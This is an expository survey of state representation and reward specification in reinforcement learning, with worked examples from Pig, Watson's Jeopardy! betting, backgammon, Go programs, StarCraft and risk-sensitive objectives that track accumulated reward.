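# State representation and reward specification for long-horizon objectives in reinforcement learning

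## State, reward, score and objective: the basic terms

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. The program, called the agent, takes an action, and its environment returns a new observation and a number called the reward. Over many rounds, a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that its actions bring more reward. Engineers have used this method to build systems that play board games and video games, control robots and choose which advertisements to show, and developers of large language models now use it too. In *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, Murphy (2024) attributes much of the method's difficulty to its generality, because a designer has to decide what to assume about the environment, what the agent's internal state will hold and how that state changes as data arrive.

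Long-horizon objectives, such as winning a match or seeing a patient through a course of treatment, depend on a long sequence of actions. Feedback on them comes late, so designers are tempted to reward something available earlier, such as the current score. The agent may also need a fact from the start to choose the right action near the end, when it may no longer be able to observe that fact.

### The decision problem

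The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule p(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function R(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. At step t the agent is in state sₜ, takes action aₜ, receives reward rₜ and moves to sₜ₊₁. A run from a starting state to an end state is an episode.

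"Markov" refers to a condition on the states:

Pr(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) = Pr(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, …, s₀, a₀)

The Markov property holds if the present state and action predict what follows, including rewards, as well as the entire past does. Whether it holds depends on how the designer describes the world. A photograph of a chessboard lacks the property because it does not show whether the king has already moved, which affects whether castling is legal. Adding the missing facts restores the property. Murphy notes that this is always possible in principle, since a designer can expand the state until it contains the whole past.

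A policy is the agent's rule for acting. It is written

π(a | s)

and gives the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. The policy's aim is a high return:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The return is the sum of the rewards from step t onwards, with each reward multiplied by γ once for every step of delay. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that lies fifteen steps ahead adds 0.86 to the return. γ can equal 1 for tasks of fixed and known length.

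Chance plays a part in most environments, so the useful quantity is an average. The value function of a policy is

Vπ(s) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s, actions chosen by π]

which is the return that the agent can expect if it starts in s and follows π from there. Most learning algorithms estimate this function or a close relative of it.

They can do so without playing out every possible future, because the return has a recursive form: Gₜ = rₜ + γGₜ₊₁. Take expectations on both sides, choose the best action at each step, and the result is the Bellman equation for the best achievable value V⋆:

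V⋆(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V⋆(s′) ]

The sum is over all next states s′. The value of a state equals the immediate reward of the best action plus the discounted value of wherever that action leads.

Murphy illustrates the equation with three cells in a column and an exit at each end. The only reward is 1, for reaching the bottom exit. With γ = 0.9, we can work backwards from that exit. The lowest cell is worth 1, since one step down collects the reward. The middle cell is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and the top cell is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Going up from the middle would be worth only 0.9 × 0.81, about 0.73, so we can tell that the best action there is down without simulating a whole episode.

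Every line of the calculation relies on the Markov property. V⋆(s′) is a single number that doesn't depend on how the agent reached s′. If two situations with different expected future rewards are labelled as the same state, no single number is right for both, and an action chosen using that number may be wrong in one of them.

### What the agent has to go on

In an MDP, the agent receives the state itself. This is rare outside simple games, and when the agent does not receive it, the word "state" can mean several things, which Murphy distinguishes with separate symbols.

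The environment state, wₜ, is everything about the world that, together with the agent's action, determines the probabilities of what happens next. For a robot that carries parcels around a hospital it includes the robot's position, the charge in its battery, which doors are locked and which ward is expecting the parcel. The observation, oₜ, is what the agent receives at one step, perhaps a single camera image. The history, hₜ, is the full sequence of observations, actions and rewards so far. The agent state, zₜ, is the summary of that history from which the agent actually chooses. An update rule produces it step by step:

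zₜ₊₁ = U(zₜ, aₜ, oₜ₊₁)

An agent computes its new agent state from the old one, its last action and the latest observation. An agent without memory uses the latest observation as its agent state. Another might keep the last four camera images, a running tally, or a belief state, which is a probability distribution over possible environment states. When observations leave out part of the environment state, the decision problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP).

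Giving the agent its whole history leaves out nothing it has received, but the history grows with every step, and Murphy points out that storing and processing it soon takes too much memory and computation for a long-lived agent. The history also never repeats within an episode, so an agent that treated each history as a new case could not apply what it learned at one moment to the next. The history therefore has to be compressed, and the practical problem is deciding what to discard.

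A statement such as "the state includes the score" is ambiguous. It could mean that the environment keeps a score, or that the agent state includes it. The policy can respond to the score only in the second case.

### When a summary is good enough

The test for an agent state compares two maxima. Let J(π) be how well policy π does on the objective, on average. A representation is sufficient if

max J(π), over policies that use only zₜ = max J(π), over policies that use all of hₜ

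A state representation is sufficient if some policy that uses only this summary does as well as the best policy that uses all the available information. Training may still fail to find such a policy, because the representation is hard to learn from or for many other reasons.

*Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (Sinha and Mahajan, 2024) addresses nearly the same question, giving two conditions under which an agent loses nothing by acting on a summary of its history. The agent state and action must predict both the expected next reward and the next agent state as well as the full history does. If both conditions hold, a designer can write a Bellman equation over agent states alone, and the policy that solves it matches the best history-based policy. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In a building where turning left is always correct, a robot can act optimally with an empty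 agent state, even though that state predicts nothing about what the robot will meet next.

State representations typically fail through state aliasing, where two situations that need different actions look the same to the agent. Murphy gives the example of a camera image of a door, which could come from many places in a building, each requiring a different action.

Take the hospital robot and two junctions that look identical. At junction A the ward lies to the left, at junction B to the right, and the robot meets each equally often. Suppose its policy receives only the current image and turns left with probability q. It is right at A with probability q and right at B with probability 1 − q, so overall it is right with probability

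½q + ½(1 − q) = ½

The q cancels, so always turning left, always turning right and tossing a coin all succeed half the time, and further training cannot improve on that. If A made up 70% of encounters, the best blind policy would always turn left. Its success rate would rise to 70%, but it would still be wrong at every B.

Now suppose that the robot passes a fire extinguisher on the way to A and none on the way to B. Remembering one bit, "extinguisher seen", raises its success rate from a half to one. The junctions look the same as before, but the agent state now includes this bit, which changes the set of policies available to the robot.

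When aliasing hides information an agent needs, acting randomly can recover some of the lost performance. Sinha and Mahajan show that a randomised policy can then beat every deterministic one, whereas an agent with its full history never needs to randomise. In the junction example, if a wrong turn loops back to the same spot, a robot that always turns left passes A at once but circles at B for ever. One that tosses a coin gets through either junction in two tries on average. One that remembers having just gone left and come back needs at most two tries, and with the extinguisher bit it needs only one.

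When two situations look alike and call for the same action, treating them as one state does no harm. It usually helps, because the agent can then use experience from either situation in both.

### Objective, reward and displayed score

J stands for success at the objective, and the return is accumulated reward. The two are the same only if someone has made them match, although we have treated them as interchangeable so far.

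The objective is what the designers want achieved, even if they haven't written it down. The reward is the number that the agent is trained to accumulate. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) separates the two with a thought experiment about a designer, Alice, and a learning agent, Bob. Bob has no access to the task Alice has in mind, so she constructs a reward function, and perhaps picks a discount factor, to convey it to him. The paper distinguishes what the task is from which signal can express it, and treats reward as an answer only to the second question. Even a careful designer can choose a reward that conveys the task badly. The paper quotes an earlier remark about the difficulty of putting a meaningful dollar figure on a scuffed wall or a dropped clean fork, and a household robot's reward function would have to contain values of this sort.

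A displayed score is a number that the environment keeps and shows, such as the goals on a scoreboard or the points in the corner of a video game. It is part of the environment state. The agent's observation may include the score, and a designer may base the reward on it, but neither implies the other.

In a football match, the objective is to win, the displayed score is the goals so far, and the reward is whatever the designer has programmed, which need not involve goals. Murphy describes a football-playing agent that receives extra reward for touching the ball. The agent might learn to repeatedly touch and leave the ball at the expense of winning. Ball contact is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the objective. It seems sensible at first because players need to touch the ball to win.

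The score can thus enter the problem as an input to the policy or as a reward. As an input, it is part of z in π(a | z), which enlarges the set of policies the agent can follow without changing how they are ranked. As a reward, it is part of the return, so it changes the ranking but not the set of policies. Observing the score doesn't by itself give the agent an incentive to increase it. The agent can play differently when ahead than when behind, but whether doing so increases its return depends on the reward.

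This arrangement rests on an assumption that Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, stated in 2004 as the reward hypothesis: everything we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) specifies the requirements that goals must meet for the hypothesis to hold. Abel and colleagues prove that some tasks have no reward function that depends only on the current state and action or on a single transition. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that a single number cannot represent goals that cannot be compared with one another. Even where the hypothesis holds, it implies only that a suitable reward exists, not that the designer has found it.

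### Two independent ways to fail

An agent can miss the objective because it cannot tell apart situations that need different actions, or because the reward favours the wrong thing. Either fault can occur without the other.

If the hospital robot receives a reward of 1 for each parcel that reaches the right ward and 0 otherwise, the reward is right for a designer who cares only about correct deliveries. But if the robot acts on the current image alone, it still goes wrong at half the junctions. With a perfect map, a record of its route and the address on the parcel, it has all the information it needs. If it is then rewarded for each metre it travels instead of for deliveries, its best policy is to drive laps.

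The two faults have different symptoms. When the agent lacks information, the return is lower than a better-informed agent would collect, so an engineer can detect the fault by adding inputs and checking whether the return rises. When the reward is wrong, the return is high but the parcels stay undelivered. The training curve does not show this, so the engineer has to measure deliveries separately.

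The faults can also interact. Sinha and Mahajan judge policies by discounted reward, while the sufficiency test above uses the objective, and the two give the same result only if the reward expresses the objective. If the robot is rewarded for each metre it travels, it may need only the current image, since a wrong turn adds as much distance as a right one. An engineer who removed every input that made no difference to the return would then remove the address on the parcel. A richer agent state can also worsen the effects of a bad reward, because it gives the robot more ways to find long laps.

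### What a state might need to contain

Beyond what the latest observation shows, four kinds of information are the usual candidates for the agent state.

- **Score so far.** This is the running total of points, money or reward. A team that is a goal down may need a riskier action than a team that is a goal up, with every player standing in the same place.
- **Time left.** This may be steps, minutes or a remaining budget. A detour that pays off in a hundred steps is worth taking only if a hundred steps remain.
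- **Task progress.** This records which parts of a job are complete. The robot in the corridor should head for the storeroom before it has collected the parcel and for the ward afterwards, though the corridor looks the same on both trips.
- **Hidden facts.** These are features of the environment that no current observation reveals, such as an opponent's cards or a door that somebody locked an hour ago. The agent may have to infer them from earlier evidence, or act to find them out.

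A designer can test each candidate quantity by varying it while holding everything else fixed and checking whether the best action for the objective changes. If it changes in situations that the agent will meet, an agent state without that quantity has an aliasing problem. Testing quantities one at a time can mislead, however, because some matter only in combination. For example, a one-goal lead hardly affects how a team should play in the first minute but may decide how it should play in the last.

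## Playing for points and playing to win

In many games the player with more points wins, so a policy that collects points as fast as possible often wins most of its games. But in some positions, maximizing the chance of winning requires different actions from collecting points quickly, and the two aims also require different information. Games are useful for studying this difference because we can often calculate or simulate the chance of winning from a position, and so measure how much playing for points lowers it.

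### Pig

Pig is a dice game in which two players race to 100 points. On each turn, a player rolls one die until they roll a 1 or choose to hold. Each roll of 2 to 6 adds its value to the turn total. Holding banks the turn total and passes the die to the other player. Rolling a 1 ends the turn and forfeits the turn total, but the player keeps any points banked earlier.

Suppose a player wants as many points as possible from the current turn and has a turn total of k. One more roll adds, on average,

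(2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6)/6 = 20/6

or about 3.3 points. It also loses k points with probability 1/6, an average loss of k/6. Rolling pays while k is below 20, and at 20 the gain and the loss are equal. The result is a popular rule, "hold at 20", which needs only one input, the turn total.

*Playing Pig Optimally* (2020) describes a position where the rule fails badly. A player has 78 points banked and a turn total of 20, and the opponent has 99. The rule says to stop at 98. The opponent then wins with anything but a 1. If the opponent does roll a 1, the first player needs only two points and also wins with anything but a 1. Whoever holds the die therefore wins with a probability p that satisfies

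p = 5/6 + (1/6)(1 − p)

so p = 6/7. Holding gives the die away and wins only 1/7 of the time, about 14%. Rolling wins immediately with probability 5/6, about 83%, and a little more often than that overall, since the opponent may also roll a 1.

Rolling can give a better chance of winning even when holding is strictly better for points. The points calculation is a tie at a turn total of exactly 20, but it favours holding at 21. With 77 points banked and a turn total of 21, the chances of winning are still 1/7 for holding and at least 5/6 for rolling.

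Todd Neller, a computer scientist, found the policy that maximises the chance of winning by value iteration, which applies the Bellman equation to every state repeatedly until the values settle. The state has three parts: the player's own score i, the opponent's score j and the turn total k. The reward is 1 for winning and 0 for everything else, with no discounting, so the value of a state is the probability P(i, j, k) of winning from it. Holding is worth

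1 − P(j, i + k, 0)

because the opponent moves next, with the scores swapped round. Rolling is worth

(1/6) [ 1 − P(j, i, 0) + P(i, j, k + 2) + … + P(i, j, k + 6) ]

and P(i, j, k) is the larger of the two. Points never enter the reward, yet both scores appear in every term.

The policy needs the player's banked score, the opponent's score and the turn total. With the opponent on 99 and a turn total of 20, a player with 80 points banked wins by holding, while a player with 78 should roll. The opponent's score matters too. Suppose a player has nothing banked and a turn total of 25. If the opponent also has nothing, holding is about right, since "hold at 20" is close to optimal when both scores are low. If the opponent has 99, holding gives the opponent a 5/6 chance of winning on their next roll, so the player should keep rolling towards 100, even though reaching it is unlikely. Because of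 state aliasing, a policy that receives only the turn total must do the same thing in both positions.

The "hold at 20" rule ignores both scores, which is a serious weakness near the end of a game but a moderate disadvantage over the whole game. *Playing Pig Optimally* reports that the optimal policy beats "hold at 20" in 58.7% of games when it goes first. When "hold at 20" goes first, it wins 47.8%, leaving 52.2% for the optimal policy. Averaged over who starts, the optimal policy wins about 55% of games. By comparison, the first player wins 53% when both play optimally.

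The inputs a policy needs also depend on the rules of the game. *Deriving the Optimal Strategy for the Two Dice Pig Game* (2022) solves a version with two dice, in which the best fixed rule, "hold at 23", wins 47.5% of games against optimal play. It then adds a rule that a player who rolls a double (other than two 1s) must roll again. A player with a turn total of 20 can reach 28 by rolling either a 3 and a 5 or two 4s, but may hold only after the 3 and 5. The paper therefore adds a fourth component to the state, one bit that records whether the last roll was such a double.

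### Watson's wagers

Watson was a question-answering computer that IBM built to play the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and in 2011 it played two of the show's champions on television. Contestants gain dollars for correct answers and lose them for wrong ones. A few clues are Daily Doubles, which only the contestant who picked the clue may answer. That contestant first bets between $5 and either their current score or a limit for the round, whichever is higher.

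If the aim were to have as much money as possible on average, the bet would be simple. A contestant who answers correctly with probability p and bets b changes their expected score by

pb − (1 − p)b = (2p − 1)b

so they should bet the maximum whenever p is above a half and the minimum whenever it is below. The opponents' scores don't come into it, and neither does the number of clues left.

Watson's bets took account of both. As Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues (2014), in *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!*, explain, the team trained a neural network called the Game State Evaluator by reinforcement learning over millions of simulated games. Its inputs included the three players' scores, the number of Daily Doubles and ordinary clues still to come, and the total dollar value of those clues. Its output, V, was an estimate of the probability that Watson would win. A separate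 model estimated p from how Watson had done on earlier clues in the same category. The value of a bet, which the team called its equity, was

E(bet) = p · V(S + bet, …) + (1 − p) · V(S − bet, …)

where S is Watson's score and the dots stand for the other inputs. Watson computed this for each candidate bet.

In one practice game, Watson had $11,000, its two opponents had $4,200 each, and its confidence p was 75%. Betting all $11,000 would have maximised expected dollars, but a bet of about $9,300 had the highest estimated chance of winning the game. The best bet for winning would have been $5 at 45% confidence and the full $11,000 at 85%, so in this position the two aims lead to the same bet when confidence is fairly low or very high, and to different bets in between.

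Watson actually bet $6,700. The team did not fully trust the evaluator, the simulator behind it or the confidence estimates, so they subtracted a penalty proportional to the gap between a bet's two outcomes. They also capped how much a wrong answer could reduce the chance of winning. In this position, these limits lowered Watson's chance of winning from 76.6% to 76.4%, but left it more than 10 points higher if the answer was wrong. Over a full game, they lowered the chance of winning by 0.3 points and reduced the average risk of a bet from 16.4% to 11.3%. Because the limits apply to Watson's chance of winning and not to its dollars, they still serve the objective while giving some protection against errors in the estimates.

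Near the end of a game, the chance of winning can change abruptly with the score. In another practice game, Watson had $19,800 against $14,300 and $13,000, with four clues left before the final round. The equity curve peaked at a bet near $3,000, which would keep Watson ahead even after a wrong answer. It began to climb steeply at $6,400, where Watson first had a chance at a lead that no opponent could overcome in the final round, and peaked again near $12,000. A rule that converts dollars into winning chances at a fixed rate cannot reproduce that shape.

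Tesauro and colleagues also measured how much the inputs improved Watson's win rate. With hand-written betting rules that used the scores but not Watson's confidence, Watson won 61% of simulated games. The neural network raised this to 64% with one default confidence for every bet, and to 67% with live confidence estimates. The opponents in these games were models of human players, but the simulator was fairly accurate. It predicted a 72% win rate for a later series of 55 practice games, and Watson won 71%.

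Human contestants bet too little by this standard. In more than 2,200 past episodes, leaders bet an average of $2,590 on the last Daily Double, compared with a recommended $5,380. Players who were behind bet $3,120, compared with a recommended $6,970. Betting too little lowered leaders' probability of winning by 0.9 to 2.2 percentage points and other players' by 4.8 to 5.5. Larger bets suit players who are behind because losing more money matters little to someone who is already likely to lose.

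The team also had to define "winning" for the televised match, which combined the scores of two games. After debating how much second place was worth, they gave it half the credit of first place. They then trained separate networks for each game. Bets still depended on the scores and remaining clues, but the best bet for the same scores could now be different.

### Backgammon for money and for a match

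Backgammon players can play for points or to win. In a money game, an ordinary win pays the stake, and more decisive wins, called gammons and backgammons, pay double and triple. Before rolling, a player may also use the doubling cube to offer to double the stake. The opponent then either concedes the current stake or accepts and gains the sole right to offer the next double. In a one-point match, only winning counts, so gammons earn nothing extra and the cube has no use.

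*PureTD* (Strehl, 2026) gives a backgammon position where the best move depends on whether the players are playing for points or to win. Zdenek Zizka, a leading player, had rolled double five in a money game and could either hit an opposing piece and attack or run with two of his back pieces. He chose to run. The table shows the value that the commercial program eXtreme Gammon assigned to each move, as expected net winnings in units of the current stake.

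| Setting | Attack | Run | Better move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money game, ignoring the cube | +0.428 | +0.531 | Run, by 0.103 |
| Money game, with the cube | +0.723 | +0.656 | Attack, by 0.067 |
| One-point match | +0.351 | +0.441 | Run, by 0.090 |

Attacking is better for money only because of the opportunities to double later, which a one-point match removes. Without the doubling cube, running wins more often (70.9% against 67.9%), wins more gammons and loses fewer, so gammons do not explain the advantage of attacking. The board and the dice are the same in every row, so an agent meant to play both forms must receive the form of play as an input.

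Even in money games, the state must include more than the board position. Strehl trained a network on 196 inputs that describe the board and four that describe the doubling cube. Three of the four encode who controls the cube, and the fourth flags whether the player is currently deciding to double. An early version lacked this flag, so it had to give the same board one value before and after a decision not to double. If the opponent would concede to a double, the position was worth exactly 1 before that decision but often much less after it. The network failed to double in positions where doubling was clearly right.

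However, the network does not need the size of the stake as an input. The stake directly determines how much the player wins, but doubling it doubles the value of every move and leaves their ranking unchanged, so the best decisions are the same at every cube value from 2 upwards. The agent does need an input showing who controls the cube, even though control earns no points by itself.

### Why Go programs give away points

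In Pig and on *Jeopardy!*, an agent that lacked the score could not play to win. In Go, two players place stones to surround territory, and the one with more points at the end wins. White moves second and receives a bonus called komi, typically 7.5 points, to compensate. If komi is fixed, the agent doesn't need to be given the score separately, because the board already contains what matters about it. The agent does also need to know whose turn it is and which earlier positions the rules forbid repeating. The designer must still decide what to train the agent to maximise.

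DeepMind's AlphaGo and its successors learned from a reward for winning that ignored the margin. They reached superhuman strength, but they often play moves that lose points when they are ahead, and they win many games narrowly. *SAI* (Morandin, Amato and colleagues, 2018) attributes this to the reward. A win by half a point gets the same reward as a win by thirty, so a program that is far ahead has no incentive to keep its lead large. The same reward causes trouble in handicap games, where one side starts so far ahead that its estimated chance of winning is nearly the same for every move.

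If the objective is to win, losing points doesn't matter as long as the win is safe. These losses do matter when people use the program to find the best move or to play with a handicap.

Using the final margin as the reward, the obvious remedy, can make a small chance of a huge win outweigh a large chance of a narrow one, as Morandin and colleagues point out. Suppose one move wins by half a point 95% of the time and loses by half a point otherwise, so its average margin is 0.45. A second move wins by 30 points 40% of the time and loses by 10 points otherwise, so its average margin is 6. A program that maximises the average margin picks the second move, which loses 60% of the time.

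### Training on the margin

Go programmers had long believed that training on the margin of victory does not work, but nobody had published a test until *Leela Zero Score* (Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues, 2022). The team took Leela Zero, an open-source reconstruction of AlphaGo Zero, shrank the board from 19×19 to 9×9, and trained the network to predict the final score difference instead of the winner. The program's search then chose moves by expected score. After each round of training, the new network replaced the old one only if it won at least 55% of 400 games, so the team still selected networks for winning.

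The resulting program played sensible Go but was weak. It lost 14 of 15 games to Carlo Metta, a strong amateur and co-author of the paper, despite reaching clearly better positions several times. It tended not to sacrifice a few stones for a better result elsewhere. In balanced positions it repeatedly played to increase its margin instead of playing for a narrow win, and lost as a result.

The team also played it against four networks from SAI, a program trained on wins and losses. In 200 games, it won 98.5% against a network rated about 2,000 Elo, 92.5% against one rated 2,500, 48% against one rated 3,000 and 15.5% against one rated 3,500. It finished about 1,500 Elo points below a SAI training run of similar length. If the Elo formula holds over a gap that wide, it would win about one game in 5,600 against its SAI counterpart.

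This is strong evidence that this particular program was worse, but weaker evidence against using the margin as a target in general. Pasqualini and colleagues report a single run on a small board. Training stalled early, and enlarging the network at 900,000 games did not help, so the program might have improved further with other settings. SAI also models several values of komi, so its reward is not the only difference from Leela Zero Score.

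*Score vs. winrate in score-based games* (Metta, 2023), a later version of the work, adds a theoretical account of games where chance affects the score. It shows that a policy that maximises the probability of winning treats uncertainty differently depending on whether it is ahead. When it is losing, it chooses actions that make the final score more variable. Go has no element of chance, but Metta proposes that a program with imperfect estimates is in much the same situation because unclear positions act like chance, and reports checking this idea with a human expert.

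Suppose the final margin follows a bell curve. A player who expects to lose by 5 points, with a standard deviation of 5, wins 16% of the time. Doubling the standard deviation raises that to 31%. A player who expects to win by 5 points should keep the standard deviation low, because doubling it cuts their chance of winning from 84% to 69%. In both cases, doubling it leaves the average margin unchanged, so training a program on the margin favors neither level of risk. This accounts for the narrow wins of AlphaGo's successors, which give up points to make winning more certain, and for the aggressive bets that suit a *Jeopardy!* player who is behind.

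Training on the margin can sometimes produce the stronger player. *On the Evolution of the MCTS Upper Confidence Bounds for Trees* (2021) compares two versions of a tree-search program for the tile-laying game Carcassonne, one rewarded for wins and one for the score difference. The score-difference version won 48 of 50 games when it moved second and 45 of 50 when it moved first. Each version was limited to 400 simulations. A likely reason is that the win-rewarded version scores a simulated win by 2 points the same as one by 40, so it gets less information from each simulation. The advantage may not hold with a larger search budget.

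### Combining the margin with the win

SAI keeps wins and losses as its training signal and learns about the margin indirectly. Its network estimates the chance of winning for every possible number of bonus points x:

ρ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(α + k + x)))

Here k is the komi, positive for White and negative for Black. The network outputs α, the expected score difference on the board, and β, which measures how sharply the result depends on a point and tends to be high when the game is nearly settled.

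To learn both numbers, the network needs games with many values of komi, but games that start with an absurd komi are unnatural. Morandin and colleagues solve this by sometimes branching a practice game when it becomes one-sided, starting a second game from that position with the komi adjusted to make it even. On a 7×7 board, this method produced very strong players. The network did not need komi as an input, because the formula adds it afterwards.

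The formula also shows why a program that is far ahead gives away points, and how to stop it. With β = 0.5, a player who is 10 points ahead after komi has an estimated 99.3% chance of winning, and a move that wastes 2 points lowers it only to 98.2%. If the player is given an imaginary penalty of 10 points, the same move lowers it from 50% to 27%. SAI's margin-seeking agents therefore average the chance of winning over a range of imaginary penalties when ahead, or bonuses when behind. A setting between 0 and 1 determines how far the range extends towards an even game, and at 0 the agent plays only to win.

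KataGo, a superhuman Go program, puts the margin directly into what it maximises, but limits its weight. Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, explains that the purpose was to make the program more useful for analysing human games and for handicap play. If x is the final score difference, the utility of a game is

U(x) = sign(x) + c · (2/π) · arctan((x − x₀)/b)

The first term is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In the second term, b is the width of the board, and x₀ is the margin the network predicts at the start of each search. The weight c began at 0.5, and Wu lowered it to 0.4 after two days of training.

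The arctangent is bounded, so the second term always lies between −c and c. With c = 0.5, every win has a utility above 0.5 and every loss a utility below −0.5, so no margin can make a loss preferable to a win. The agent may still accept a little risk to gain points. On a 19×19 board, a guaranteed gain of 10 points over x₀ adds about 0.15 to the utility, as much as raising the winning probability by 8 percentage points. Because the arctangent flattens out, gains far beyond x₀ add little more, which limits the incentive to gamble on an unlikely landslide.

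### Score as input and score as target

KataGo also uses the score outside its utility. Its network predicts the final score and the owner of each point on the board, and errors in these predictions count towards its training loss. Wu found that this noticeably speeds up learning. The owner of each point shows which part of the board the network misjudged, which can't be learned from the fact of a lost game alone. Predicting the score therefore improves the network's representation of the board without adding any reward for a larger score.

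Whether the agent receives the score as input is a separate choice. In text adventures, the player types commands and earns points for progress. *Algorithmic Improvements for Deep Reinforcement Learning applied to Interactive Fiction* (2019) uses a network that keeps separate estimates of each action's value for different scores, because the score can indicate progress that the on-screen text does not show. The agent is still trained to gain points, so the score is both part of the state and the source of reward.

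In StarCraft, a strategy game about building and commanding an army, playing for points can conflict with playing to win, so a designer may want an agent to do only one of them. *On Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft* (2018) reports that an agent rewarded with the game's built-in score sometimes passed up the best moment to attack the enemy base while it kept collecting points. Rewarding only wins and losses avoided that conflict, but at a high difficulty level it produced a relatively poor agent, and a hand-designed reward did better.

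A designer who drops the score from the reward for this reason may still need to keep it as an input. In Pig, the policy that plays to win gets no reward for points, but its choice on every roll depends on both players' scores. Leela Zero Score, by contrast, received no running score as an input but was trained to maximise the final score.

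## Accumulated reward as part of the state

In Pig and *Jeopardy!*, the best decision depends on the score so far. The same is true of many other objectives that are not an expected sum of rewards. For example, an agent may have to reach a target, so that every total at or above it is equally good. More generally, a designer may want to maximize the expected value of u(total), where u is a utility function that gives the value of each possible total.

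A designer concerned about bad outcomes may use conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), which at level τ is the average return over the worst fraction τ of outcomes. Suppose a policy returns 10 in 90% of episodes and −20 in the other 10%. Its average return is 7. Its CVaR is −20 at the 10% level and −5 at the 20% level, because half of the worst 20% of episodes return −20 and the other half return 10.

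### A target of 3 points

Suppose an agent has one step left and needs a total of 3 points. The safe action gives 1 point. The risky action gives 3 points with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise. The agent arrives with either 0 or 2 points, each half the time, and the two situations are otherwise identical.

| Points so far | Chance of reaching 3, safe action | Chance of reaching 3, risky action |
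|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 40% |
| 2 | 100% | 40% |

If a policy cannot see the points so far and plays safe with probability q, it reaches the target with probability

½ · 0.4(1 − q) + ½ · [q + 0.4(1 − q)] = 0.4 + 0.1q

A policy that doesn't observe the points can do no better than always playing safe, which succeeds 50% of the time. A policy that observes them can gamble at 0 points and play safe at 2, which succeeds 70% of the time.

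An agent that maximises expected points always gambles in the last step, because gambling gains 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 points on average and not gambling gains 1. It therefore reaches the target only 40% of the time. Showing it the points so far would not help, because they add the same amount to the total whichever action it takes. The policy that succeeds 70% of the time gains only 1.1 points on average in that step, so the agent would still reject it. As in Pig, the agent needs the points as an input but not as its reward.

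### Why the Bellman equation fails

Let c be the reward collected so far and G the reward still to come. For an ordinary expected sum,

E[c + G] = c + E[G]

so c has no effect on which action is best, and a single value for each state is enough. If u is not a straight line, E[u(c + G)] generally does not split up in this way. The same future rewards can be valuable at one c and worthless at another, so no single number V(s) is right for both. Applying u to the future rewards alone doesn't help. In the example, that would mean looking for 3 further points, and the agent would always gamble. *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) describes the same failure for measures of risk, whose nonlinearity breaks the step-by-step decomposition.

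The remedy is to add c to the state. This running record is called the stock. Without discounting, the Bellman equation becomes

V(s, c) = maxₐ E[V(s′, c + r)], with V(end, c) = u(c)

In the example, the last step is worth 0.4 when the stock is 0, and 1 when the stock is 2. An agent choosing one step earlier can use these two numbers like any other state values.

The stock also makes the rest of the reward history unnecessary. In *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning*, Lepel and Barakat (2024) consider fixed-length tasks in which the state and action determine the reward. They prove that for any policy that uses the full history, some policy that uses only the current state, stock and time step produces the same distribution of total reward. The new policy averages the original policy's action probabilities over all histories that lead to the same state,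 stock and time step, weighted by how often each history occurs. It then reaches each combination of the three, and each final total, as often as the original policy does. The state, stock and time step are therefore sufficient for any objective that depends only on the distribution of the total.

The resulting policy may be random, although a deterministic policy does just as well when the objective is an expected utility. Under cumulative prospect theory, a model of human choice in which people misjudge probabilities, the optimal policy can need to be random even when the agent observes its accumulated reward.

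For some utilities u, the agent can rank its actions without knowing c, the reward accumulated so far. If u is a straight line, c adds the same constant to every action's value, so the ranking doesn't change. If u(x) = −exp(−x), then u(c + G) = exp(−c) · u(G), where G is the future return. Here c multiplies every action's value by the same positive number, which also leaves the ranking unchanged. Lepel and Barakat cite an earlier proof that, among continuous increasing utilities, only straight lines and exponentials have this property in general.

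An engineer can also keep a standard learning algorithm and replace each reward r with

u(c + r) − u(c)

These differences add up to u(final total) − u(initial stock), so maximising their expected sum also maximises expected utility. In the example, the agent receives 1 on the step that takes its total to 3 or more, and 0 otherwise. The new reward depends on the stock c, so the state has to include c as well. Without it, a policy trained on the new reward would succeed at most 50% of the time.

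### Discounting and the initial stock

Bäuerle and Ott (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria*, introduced the stock to optimise CVaR, which they call average-value-at-risk. Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, apply it to a much wider range of objectives. With discounting, the update is

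c′ = (c + r)/γ

The division by γ keeps past and future rewards in the same units. Instead of shrinking future rewards at each step, the update enlarges the record of past ones, which gives

c₀ + G₀ = γᵗ(cₜ + Gₜ)

The agent can therefore compare its options using cₜ + Gₜ without knowing how many steps have passed, if multiplying all outcomes by γᵗ does not change which ones it prefers.

For example, suppose γ = ½, one cell in a grid gives a reward of 2, and the agent should end with a discounted return of exactly ¼. Its stock starts at −¼ and doubles at each step without reward, to −½, −1 and then −2. If the agent collects the reward on the fourth step, its stock becomes (−2 + 2)/½ = 0. It has then met the target, because the discounted reward is 2 × ⅛ = ¼.

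The designer can instruct the agent by choosing its initial stock. If each apple is worth 1, there is no discounting, and the objective is to finish with a stock as close to 0 as possible, the agent should collect three apples when it starts at −3 and two when it starts at −2. The same trained policy can follow both instructions.

CVaR takes one more step, because the cut-off for the worst outcomes depends on the policy. For a return G,

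CVaR at level τ = max over b of { b − (1/τ) · E[max(b − G, 0)] }

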